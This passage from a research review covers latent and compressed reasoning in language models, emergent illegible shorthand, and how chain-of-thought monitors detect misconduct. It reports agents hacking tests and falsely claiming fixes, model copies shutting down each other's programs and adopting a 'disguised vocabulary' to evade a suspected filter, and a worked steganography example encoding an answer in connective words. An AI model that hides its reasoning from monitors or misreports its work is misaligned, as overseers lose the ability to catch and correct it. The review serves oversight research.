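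Researchers have found several ways around this. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) leaves the vectors out of the calculation, so they change only through their effect on the words of the answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a substitute for the missing probability. It runs each step four times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, fits a bell curve to the resulting vectors, and measures how likely the actual vector is under that curve.

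With this method, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter CODI model on GSM8K barely changed, from 55.2% to 55.3%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 67.5% to 70.3%. You et al. measured these gains against the same model before reinforcement learning, so the results do not show whether it needed fewer rollouts than a model that reasons in words.

*Latent-GRPO* contains the most direct comparison, with learning curves for soft tokens and for words. The 1-billion-parameter soft-token model improved more slowly at first, probably because it had to learn both which words to mix and how much weight to give each. The model using words then collapsed, while the soft-token model kept improving over 10,000 training steps. Their best scores were close, averaging 58.3% for soft tokens and 58.0% for words. The gap was wider with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored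 41.7% with soft tokens and 37.5% with words.

Several differences between the runs make this advantage hard to interpret. The soft-token models could write up to 128 tokens per attempt on the easier problems and 4,096 on the harder ones, while the models using words could write 512 and 8,192. On one competition test, the larger model's reasoning in words averaged 7,500 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts during training. The soft-token runs used eight rollouts per question, but the paper gives no number for the runs in words. The collapse also suggests that the settings for the runs in words were poor, since developers routinely train such models for long periods without a collapse.

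The curves also measure training in steps, not computation, which may hide an advantage of the soft-token model. On the easier tests, it used 21 tokens of reasoning per problem, while the other model used 94, so it could make about 4.4 times as many attempts with the same number of generated tokens. It might therefore have been ahead for the same amount of computation, even when it was behind after the same number of steps.

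Ramji and colleagues' results give some indirect support for compact notations. Across three models and up to five tests, reinforcement learning always improved the symbolic version at least as much as the version in words. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's gains in points.

| Test | Gain in words | Gain in abstract symbols |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.0 | 6.1 |
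| AIME 2025 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.4 | 4.9 |

The symbolic version started lower each time, so it had more room to improve. The start and end points also don't show how many rollouts either version needed.

Tanmay and colleagues' ORION project suggests the opposite. Their terse format made attempts faster but did not help the model learn more from each one. Trained with the reward that favours short correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 41.5% on six mathematics tests when it kept its ordinary style and 32.3% when it first learned the terse format. The format may have made training steadier, though. Another model, Agentica-24K, collapsed after about 300 steps in its ordinary style, while the versions that had learned the format completed their training.

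Vectors might be useful only during training. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used soft tokens with added noise to make a model explore more widely during reinforcement learning. The model did not need written solutions to imitate, and it performed best when it returned to ordinary tokens after training. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) describes a similar approach. If such training saves rollouts, developers could use it and still release a model that reasons in words.

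### Tokens written in use

The evidence that these methods save tokens is much stronger than the evidence that they save training data. Abstract symbols make answers up to 11.6 times shorter with almost the same accuracy, and ORION's format shortens them by a similar amount. But part of such savings can come from training a model to be brief, whatever notation it uses.

The Off-Policy experiment shows this most clearly. After reinforcement learning, reasoning in ordinary words took the same number of tokens as reasoning in State Machine and was three points more accurate. In one case, the model using words had shortened its reasoning to "20+10=30, 30*3=90", which is still easy to follow.

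In ORION's results, the benefit of a new format depends on the problem. The table compares Agentica-24K before training with two versions trained with the same reward for brevity. The scores for the ordinary style presumably come from before its training collapsed.

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 1,841 | 36% | 7,049 |
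| Ordinary style, rewarded for brevity | 83% | 504 | 33% | 4,379 |
| Terse format, rewarded for brevity | 81% | 424 | 24% | 1,307 |

On MATH-500, the reward alone produced nearly all the saving. On the harder competition problems, the terse format saved much more, but its accuracy was nine points lower.

Replacing words with vectors does not always shorten the reasoning. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in soft tokens, and it used an average of 6,517 tokens per problem. The same model trained to reason in ordinary words used 5,298.

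The saving in time can also be smaller than the saving in tokens. On programming problems, the method in *LaDi-RL* (2026) uses 64 latent tokens and 359 written ones, compared with 3,447 for ordinary reasoning. The total number of tokens falls by 88%, but the time per problem falls by only 43%, from 6.5 to 3.7 seconds. The method produces its latent tokens by diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it repeatedly, so each one can take more computation than a written token.

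Methods like Coconut keep their latent reasoning short partly because they have to. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that longer chains of vectors can drift further from anything the model was trained on, and that adding vectors makes training unstable and lowers accuracy. The small number of vectors may therefore reflect the limits of the training method more than the efficiency of the reasoning.

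### What has to come first

Headline savings usually leave out the work that makes a method possible. The table lists the main requirements.

| Method | Needed before or during training |
|---|---|
| CoCoMix | A finished GPT-2, its sparse autoencoder, and extra positions in the new model |
| Ruan and colleagues' added thoughts | A model to write about 2.3 tokens for each token of original text |
| ORION | About 40,000 solutions written by GPT-4.1 |
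| Abstract symbols | 600,000 worked examples with written reasoning, and three warm-up rounds |
| Coconut | Written solutions, training in stages, and repeated passes that cannot run in parallel |
| You and colleagues' reinforcement learning | A trained latent model, and four runs of each latent step |

Nearly all of these methods depend on a model or a person that has already reasoned in words. The soft-token models in *Latent-GRPO* also needed supervised training first, because a model that reasons in words could not learn to reason in soft tokens through reinforcement learning alone.

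Training in stages can also require many passes through the training data. According to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), the original Coconut experiments on logic puzzles used 50. The larger models in that paper, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, needed only one pass per stage, so the number of passes may fall as models improve.

The stages themselves are harder to avoid, and *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. When a model writes its reasoning, training can correct each token, but there is no correct answer for what a vector should contain. An untrained model therefore tends to find shortcuts from surface features of the question to the answer. If it then learns from vectors it produced using those shortcuts, it keeps using them. Gradually replacing written steps with vectors gives the vectors useful content from the beginning.

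### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would start with one base model and train three versions of it on the same problems:

- One version reasons in ordinary language, with a reward for correct answers only.
- Another is also held to ordinary language, but earns a bonus for brevity.
- A third earns the same bonus and is free to use its own notation, such as abstract symbols.

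Comparing the two ordinary-language versions would show the effect of brevity, and comparing the two brief versions would show the effect of the notation. Without the brief version in ordinary words, researchers could mistake savings from the reward for savings from the new notation.

Every version should get the same worked examples, the same number of rollouts per question, and equal effort in tuning its settings. Length limits should be high enough that they rarely cut off an attempt. The researchers should also repeat the test with different numbers of worked examples, perhaps 10,000, 60,000 and 600,000, because a notation that needs a long warm-up would look worst with the smallest set.

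The main result would be a pair of learning curves for each version. One would plot accuracy on unseen problems against the number of rollouts. The other would plot it against total computation, including any teacher model and every warm-up stage. For any accuracy *a*, the saving in rollouts is

S(a) = N_words(a) / N_free(a)

where N is the number of rollouts each version needs to reach that accuracy. A value above 1 means that the free notation learns from fewer attempts.

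The better method could easily differ between the two curves. Suppose the brief version in ordinary words reaches 70% accuracy after 200,000 rollouts of 600 tokens each, while the free notation takes 300,000 rollouts of 150 tokens. S is then 0.67, so the free notation needs 50% more rollouts. But it generates 45 million tokens instead of 120 million, so training could still take much less computing power. A developer with few checkable problems would prefer ordinary words, while one with plenty of problems but little computing power would prefer the free notation.

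The researchers should also report results separately for problems the base model almost never solves, where the theory predicts the largest saving in rollouts. They should include kinds of problems absent from training, since a notation fitted to one kind may not help with another.

Existing work comes close to parts of this design. The Off-Policy experiment used one base model, the same problems and the same reward for brevity, but it reported only final scores, and its author chose the notations. *Latent-GRPO* reports full curves and uses matched worked examples, but its length limits were unequal, and it did not include a version that reasoned in words and was rewarded for brevity.

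A large laboratory could manage the computation. Tanmay and colleagues' longest runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 32 processors for up to six days, or 192 processor-days. At that rate, training three versions three times each would take about 1,700 processor-days for each quantity of worked examples, plus the warm-up. It would take less if the compact versions ran faster.

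## Do models develop a private shorthand without being taught one?

Models could develop their own notation without deliberate training, because a reward for correct answers doesn't constrain how they word their reasoning. During training, several reasoning models have started to mix languages, use words in odd ways or write in dense private abbreviations. It is much less certain that this strange text helps them reach better answers.

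### Mixed languages and odd words

The first well-known case came in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Pressure to save tokens can't explain this, because the model's rewards didn't depend on length. DeepSeek rewarded the next version, R1, for keeping to one language. Mixing has since reappeared in OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

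OpenAI's models also developed a peculiar vocabulary within English, which drew attention through Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI of whether models covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. The news site The Decoder reported that the models used words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than they appear in general web text, up to 60,000 times as often for "overshadow". The odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they were not specific to situations where a model had something to hide.

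Some of the words had fairly stable meanings that a reader can learn as jargon. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. But "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one use to the next. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, read out a passage that included "we can glean synergy customizing illusions. But we may produce disclaim vantage", and asked whether the model had schemed.

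This vocabulary seems to have developed in two stages. The unusual words became more common while OpenAI was training its o3 model to solve problems, before any safety training. Long repetitive strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were rare at that point and became common only after safety training, which included imitating example chains of thought. The repetition therefore can't be a shorthand that o3 learned to solve problems, but the new uses of words might be.

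When one user asked o3 what a string of eight of these words meant, it counted letters and tried synonyms. It then combined the same words into a 14-word phrase, which it wrote 14 times in a row without recognizing that this was the behavior it was trying to explain. This is some evidence that the repeated strings mean little, although a model might use text in its reasoning that it can't explain when asked.

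### Claude's card puzzle

The most extreme published example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The reasoning is often "dense, jargon-filled, or telegraphic", and a few passages are almost completely illegible.

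Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Two earlier Claude models summarised them and rated how surprising the behaviour was, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible during long rollouts. According to Anthropic, "The model starts using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis". It usually returned to more normal prose just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

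The worst environment was a card puzzle, where, near the end of training, the model began in understandable language that "gradually becomes incomprehensible in most episodes with long reasoning". The printed excerpt consists mostly of hyphens, arrows, card symbols and skulls, with a German curse and a long scream of frustration.

A reader can still work out parts of it. The model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL", which looks like a record of three spaces for parking cards and how many remain free. The next step needs a space for the eight of hearts, but none is left, and the model writes two skulls, apparently to mark a dead end. Other terms, such as "rotator" and "at crack", are harder to work out because the excerpt doesn't define them. Someone who had read many of these transcripts might be able to compile a glossary.

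The readable fragments suggest that the model uses at least some of the notation to keep track of the puzzle, while o3's repeated strings don't appear to serve that purpose. Anthropic chose the excerpt as an extreme case. It shows that a leading model's reasoning can drift very far from ordinary language, but not that the model gained anything from this, because the card doesn't compare the model's success with and without this style.

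### Does illegible reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined this question in 14 models. In the main test of DeepSeek-R1, the model answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text.

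R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Their average scores were 4.30 for R1, 4.59 for R1-Zero and 3.78 for QwQ. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Larger models tended to reason less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

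To test whether the strange text mattered, Jose cut chains of thought off where they became illegible and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. The illegible text may have helped the model answer, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that followed and gave the model less text in which to compute. Cutting a clear chain of thought in half would probably lower accuracy too. A fair comparison would cut legible chains at the same places.

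Two other results suggest that length matters more. Another researcher found that QwQ answered correctly more often when given its less legible chains of thought, but the advantage disappeared after adjusting for their length. Jose also collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, the more legible attempts did better or worse, but some such differences will arise by chance.

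A more basic problem emerged in 2026. R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and some set it up badly. A faulty setup can make R1 lapse into what the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist calls "token soup", which looks almost as if someone had picked words at random. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026), the same experiment run through a different host gave very different results:

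| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The new host's version was more readable and more accurate, which suggests that the original host had damaged the model. About 70% of the original run's most illegible attempts ended in wrong answers. On questions where the original reasoning was very illegible on average, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the new host. That gap is probably somewhat too large, because the questions were selected for how illegible the original reasoning was.

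A fault like this could also make nonsense more common on harder questions, because they take more tokens to answer. Suppose a badly hosted model has a 5% chance of collapsing into nonsense in every 1,000 tokens. It would then produce nonsense about 10% of the time on an easy question that takes 2,000 tokens and about 64% of the time on a hard one that takes 20,000, even though the nonsense helped with neither.

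In a reply to the rerun, Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper had not supported some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had given some text high illegibility scores because it was hard to follow rather than meaningless. In one example from the rerun, GPT-4o rated a chain of thought as less legible partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers who don't know SMILES, a standard way of writing molecules as text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, an online post, also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of AI judges.

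Jose still argued that illegible text might help a model more than no text, even if it helps less than clear reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this, but suspected that the gibberish from the original host did not help at all. The findings for QwQ may depend less on the host, though Jose was not confident of that. The study therefore leaves open whether illegible text helps a model, and its figures for R1 should not count as evidence of what training does to a model's language.

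### Four explanations

Models may develop shorthand because it usefully compresses their reasoning. A private term can stand for an idea that would otherwise take a sentence, as "watchers" stands for the people who may review the model's work. The list of occupied spaces in Claude's puzzle is far shorter than a description in words. But compression does not explain why o3 would write the same phrase 14 times. Several models more capable than o3 reason in much more ordinary English, so high performance doesn't depend on o3's vocabulary.

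**Harmless residue.** Reinforcement learning can preserve words that do nothing, because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Take the earlier group of 16 attempts with four successes, in which each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose "marinade" turns up by chance in one attempt and has no effect on it. The attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of being a success, so the average push on the word is

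0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0

The reward does not consistently discourage the word, and chance can make it more common. The word can also spread because it appears in attempts that succeed for other reasons. If it mostly appears in long attempts, and 40% of those succeed, the average push becomes about +0.35, even though the word contributes nothing.

Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that longer reasoning improves scores but costs more, which gives developers a strong reason to penalise length. If they penalise it heavily enough, the model might condense its language until people can no longer reconstruct the meaning. This plausibly explains clipped phrasing, but it cannot explain R1-Zero, which had no length penalty, and it fits poorly with the skulls and hyphens in Claude's transcript, which presumably add tokens.

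Unstable training may cause a particular run to reinforce gibberish by accident. When Meta trained its Code World Model, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first. It could increase again later, especially on long programming tasks, because some attempts that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them. Better settings might have prevented this, in which case the gibberish would reflect a flaw in the training more than a general tendency of reasoning models.

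These explanations can all be partly right. Length pressure might introduce an abbreviation that is useful at first, for example, and residue might keep it in circulation after it stops being useful. Researchers could learn more about what a strange passage does by replacing only that passage and leaving the rest of the reasoning in place:

| If the passage... | Delete it | Replace it with filler of equal length | Replace it with a plain-English version |
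|---|---|---|---|
| carries information | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy mostly holds |
| only gives the model room to compute | accuracy falls | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |
| is residue | accuracy holds | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |

The results would need careful interpretation, because any edit leaves the model with text unlike its own, which alone can lower accuracy. Someone would also have to understand the passage before rewriting it in plain English.

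### Is the shorthand human?

In a 2026 online debate, researchers disagreed about whether reasoning models are starting to develop their own language. The sceptical side examined DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developer had penalised it for long reasoning and for mixing languages. As its chains of thought went on, the model dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas, and shortened names. In logic puzzles about animals, it wrote "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

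The shorthand saved almost no tokens, although it looks like compression. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model therefore seems more likely to have been imitating people's hasty notes, which save letters rather than tokens, than inventing an efficient code.

The occasional Chinese text had a similar explanation. In one case, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so someone typing Chinese by pronunciation can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing. The sceptics added that people solving hard problems do invent notation, as they did for calculus, but only as a small addition to their existing language.

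Their opponents replied that the meanings of words drift by default when nothing in training holds them in place, and that nobody was predicting an entirely new language. They added that shorthand with human origins can still be unreadable to outsiders, as a colleague's private notes can be. They also argued that o3's vocabulary had grown more common during training, which hurried human notes would not explain.

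The two sides also disagreed about what readable models show. The sceptics thought the fairly ordinary reasoning of Claude, Gemini, Grok and many Chinese models suggested that o3 was an exception. They believed much depended on the style a model already reasoned in when reinforcement learning began. Their opponents answered that developers may have trained those models' reasoning to look readable, directly or by accident. Anthropic had done so with earlier Claude models, and later Claude models learned from the earlier ones' reasoning. Outsiders don't know whether most other companies did the same.

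That reply makes the default-drift view hard to test. If illegible reasoning is evidence for drift and legible reasoning is only evidence of hidden countermeasures, no observation can count against the view. It could be tested clearly if a developer disclosed that it had put no pressure on a model's reasoning at any stage, including through the examples the model first imitated.

Claude's card puzzle, which Anthropic published after much of this debate, partly supports each side. The model came from a family that people had cited for its readable English, yet its reasoning drifted far from that, so starting from readable reasoning does not fully prevent drift. But the drift was concentrated in a few environments with long attempts, and most of the model's reasoning was only somewhat denser than before. This suggests that the task and the length of the attempt matter a great deal.

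### Drift, hidden codes and alien concepts

Schulz distinguishes three kinds of unreadable reasoning. In linguistic drift, the model develops new words or new uses for old ones, and a reader can see that something is wrong. In steganography, the text looks normal but contains a hidden message. In alien reasoning, the model uses concepts that people don't have, so there is no straightforward translation. Schulz compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics.

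A model could hide the answer to the car problem, 120, in a paragraph about something else. Suppose it writes "so" for 1 and "thus" for 0 whenever it connects two sentences. Seven connecting words could then spell 1111000, which is 120 in binary, and a reader would see nothing odd. Harder reasoning would need more text, and the model would have to keep that text sensible while encoding the reasoning in it.

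A penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model discourages visible drift, but Schulz notes that it might make hidden codes more likely, since a code inside conventional sentences would escape the penalty. A model that must write understandable answers is also less likely to develop a separate language, because it would have to maintain both. Alien concepts would probably appear only in very capable models, once human ways of thinking had begun to limit their performance.

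Nearly all the strange text seen so far is linguistic drift. When Schulz wrote in 2025, models had hidden their reasoning to a significant degree only after researchers instructed or trained them to, and none had been seen choosing to do so unprompted. Schulz expected that a model that chose to hide its reasoning would start by altering its vocabulary, because steganography is harder.

Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic accidentally started several copies of Mythos 5 in the same working directory and they began shutting down one another's programs. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to switch to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This was a single incident in a partly broken setup, and Anthropic's monitoring found it, but it shows that a model may deliberately change its wording, without being told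 to, when it believes its reasoning is being watched.

There is no comparable example of alien reasoning, and one would be hard to recognise, because a passage that nobody can translate might express a new concept, but it might also be noise or shorthand that has drifted too far to read without a glossary. The parts of Claude's puzzle notation that can be worked out concern cards, columns and empty spaces, although the notation looks alien at first.

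## What do overseers lose when they cannot read the reasoning?

Overseers use the chain of thought as evidence of what a model is doing and why. They can lose this evidence if the model reasons in a form they can't understand, such as abstract tokens or shorthand that has drifted from ordinary language. They can also lose it if the model writes less of its reasoning because more of the work happens in its internal vectors. Better monitors or translators might make unreadable reasoning useful again, but they can't recover reasoning from a text that leaves it out.

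### How a monitor uses written reasoning

A monitor is usually a second language model. It receives a record of what the working model, or agent, has done and a question such as "Did the agent cheat on the tests?" Its answer can trigger an automatic block or send the case to a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

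Suppose a programming task demands a speed that no honest program can reach, but the agent's program passes the speed test. The explanation might be one line among hundreds that replaces the computer's clock so that a slow program appears fast. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an impossible coding task in which the agent wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating", where monkey patching means replacing part of a program while it runs. A monitor that reads this reasoning can check the code for a replaced clock. In another attempt, the agent hacked the tests and told the user it had made the fix, but its reasoning mentioned nothing improper, so a monitor had only the code and a false report to examine.

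### Unreadable reasoning and unwritten reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate the two losses using mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's output. Monitoring can't work if mutual information is zero, but a value above zero isn't enough, because the monitor may fail to extract what the text contains. They call that failure the information gap.

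Suppose an agent cheats on half its tasks, so whether it cheated is one bit of information. If it writes the symbol Q whenever it cheats and never otherwise, its reasoning contains the entire bit. A monitor that doesn't know what Q means can only guess whether the agent cheated, though it could probably learn the meaning from a few dozen labelled examples. If the agent writes the same kind of string whether it cheats or not, the mutual information between its reasoning and its cheating is zero, and the monitor can't learn to detect cheating from the reasoning, however many examples it studies.

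The legibility and coverage scores described earlier roughly match this division. Emmons and colleagues applied them to several leading models in 2025, and both scores were high. They intended the scores to track a model's default behaviour, and say developers still need separate stress tests for models that deliberately evade monitoring.

The forms of reasoning covered so far differ in which loss they cause:

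| Form of reasoning | Is the text hard to read? | Does less reasoning reach the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted shorthand | Partly | Only if the model also drops steps |
| Abstract tokens | Yes | Possibly, since the string is short |
| Vector feedback with no written tokens | There is no text | Yes |
| Recurrent depth with a chain of thought in English | No | Possibly, since each token follows more hidden computation |
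| Ordinary model with more no-CoT capability | No | Possibly, since it needs to write less |

The last row shows that even a model that writes clear English can become harder to monitor if it leaves out most of what matters.

### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, measure monitorability by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attempts with the target behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of other attempts that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two, so rates of 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.855. If recall drops to 0.50 because the agent's reasoning becomes harder to read, the score falls to 0.475. A monitor that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.25.

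The fall in the score understates the practical damage. If 100 of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, the monitor used to miss 10 of them and now misses 50. It raises about 495 false alarms in both cases.

The researchers chose this product because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts the usual measures. F1, a common one, combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad attempts and 99% of the rest has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all attempts are bad. If only 1% are bad, false alarms are as common as real ones and F1 drops to about 0.66, although the monitor hasn't changed. The product is 0.98 in both cases, so it is suitable for comparing models, but developers can't tell from it how many false alarms people will have to check.

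### Three ways to find out what the model really did

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the reasoning they are testing. Guan and colleagues used three ways of getting that answer in their 13 evaluations, which contain 24 test environments in all.

In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model picks option D on 25% of attempts at a four-choice question, and on 85% after the prompt adds that a professor recommends D. Assuming the recommendation never makes the model reject D, it accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Nobody can tell which individual answers the recommendation caused, so a monitor gets full credit for recall if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags half of them gets 0.50 / 0.706,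 or about 0.71.

This standard is lenient. If the model follows the note on 80% of attempts and guesses on the rest, the note caused 94% of the D answers. The researchers recommend tests in which the model rarely gives the target answer unprompted, because the minimum is then close to the true figure.

**Known solution paths.** Experts listed every method they knew for solving certain mathematics and physics problems. One problem is to find how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, must travel to cover 1,000 metres in its lifetime, and the experts found three methods. When a model answers correctly, it has almost certainly used one of the listed methods, so the monitor should be able to find signs of one in the reasoning. This test measures only recall, because a model with a wrong answer may have used a valid method but made an arithmetic error.

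In some tasks, overseers can detect misconduct from the result alone. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the program passes every test, the model must have subverted the tests.

These evaluations measure only whether the reasoning helps a monitor predict something researchers can check, so the reasoning doesn't have to be complete or sincere. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

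### What the monitors found

The main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. In some tests it received only the agent's chain of thought, in others only the agent's actions and final answer, and in others all three. Guan and colleagues treat the actions-only condition as a guide to what overseers would still have if models reasoned in neuralese.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. When the researchers let monitors reason for longer, those that could see the chain of thought also improved faster. Overseers who can't read the reasoning may therefore gain less from putting more effort into monitoring.

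The monitors still did badly at detecting when a model had changed its judgement of an anecdote to agree with the user. They also missed cases in which an agent falsely said it had finished a task after its tools had failed. An agent can tell a lie like that without planning it first, so the lie may not appear in its reasoning.

OpenAI's models were usually easier to monitor than the three outside models in the comparison, but all the monitors were also OpenAI models and may have been better at reading reasoning in a familiar style. Similarly, a monitor related to the agent might understand an invented notation that an independent monitor can't.

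### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

Monitorability generally rose with the length of the reasoning, including when the researchers raised a model's reasoning effort. They also followed o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a temporary drop in the middle of the Codex run. These changes largely followed the number of reasoning tokens. A model that the researchers deliberately trained to be hard to monitor also scored much lower, mainly because it wrote far less.

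OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a companion article, describes a practical use of this relationship. The company trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold and gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The small model uses more computation per answer and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each size only once, and the medium model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

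Overseers can also get more text by asking the agent questions afterwards, such as whether it used a hint. In preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, especially when the agent had originally reasoned little. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before replying, rather than from the replies themselves. Follow-up questions can therefore recover some reasoning the agent had not written down, but if the agent thinks in its own notation, overseers may not be able to read the new reasoning either.

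### What this means for a compact notation

These results suggest that shorter reasoning is harder to monitor, but they don't show whether a compact notation is. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning usually meant more reasoning in ordinary language, whereas a notation can shorten the text by putting the same steps into fewer tokens.

To separate these cases, suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut, and each step the monitor can read has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. With n readable steps, the chance that at least one reveals the shortcut is 1 − 0.95^n. Each compact version below uses a quarter as many tokens as the full sentences.

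| Reasoning | Steps written | Steps the monitor can read | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 60 | 60 | 95% |
| Compact notation, fully readable | 60 | 60 | 95% |
| Compact notation, half readable | 60 | 30 | 79% |
| Ordinary sentences, but fewer of them | 15 | 15 | 54% |

Terse algebra belongs in the second row, since it shortens the text without hiding any steps. Abstract tokens may fall below the last row, because a monitor with no dictionary can't read any of them. Real steps aren't independent, and only one or two reveal anything. Ordinary-language reasoning might also include asides, such as "this is arguably cheating", that don't help solve the problem. A monitor may depend most on these asides, but a reward for brevity would tend to remove them even if it kept every step of the solution.

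*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) provides some direct evidence that compression makes models harder to monitor. It used a test model that had become less monitorable because training had compressed its reasoning. But nobody has yet run OpenAI's full set of evaluations on a model that reasons in abstract tokens, using a monitor that has learned to read them.

### Can another model use the trace?

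Transfer utility tests whether reasoning makes sense to anyone other than the model that wrote it. Researchers give the reasoning, or trace, to a weaker model and see whether it solves more problems. If the weaker model solves 30% of a set of problems alone and 70% with the traces, the traces have raised its accuracy by 40 points. Traces that only the original model can use would not raise the weaker model's accuracy.

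The test can help distinguish reasoning that is written but unreadable from reasoning that was never written. If a weaker model gains nothing from a set of abstract strings, researchers could teach it the notation using other problems and test it again. If it then gains 25 points, the strings contained useful steps that it could not read before. If it still gains nothing, the original model may have reasoned outside the strings, or the weaker model may not have learned the notation well enough.

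A trace shouldn't get credit for just stating the answer. "The distance is 120 km" would help a weaker model with the car problem without explaining anything, so researchers have to remove the answer or stop the trace before it appears. Chang and colleagues' training reward, described earlier, was similarly higher when a frozen model could answer from the decoded text.

Transfer utility measures whether another model can use the problem-solving in a trace, so a high score doesn't guarantee good oversight. A trace might help another model solve a programming task but omit that the agent also copied a password. A single sentence admitting to cheating could be enough for a monitor to catch it, even if that sentence doesn't help a weaker model with the task. Transfer utility therefore complements tests of whether a monitor can detect misconduct.

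### Why models may need to write less

The other loss, unwritten reasoning, can grow even if developers never introduce a new notation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. It uses two indirect measures, no-CoT capability (how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning) and CoT controllability (how well it can change the way it reasons in text when instructed to).

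Better prediction in pretraining and some architectural changes made models more capable without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

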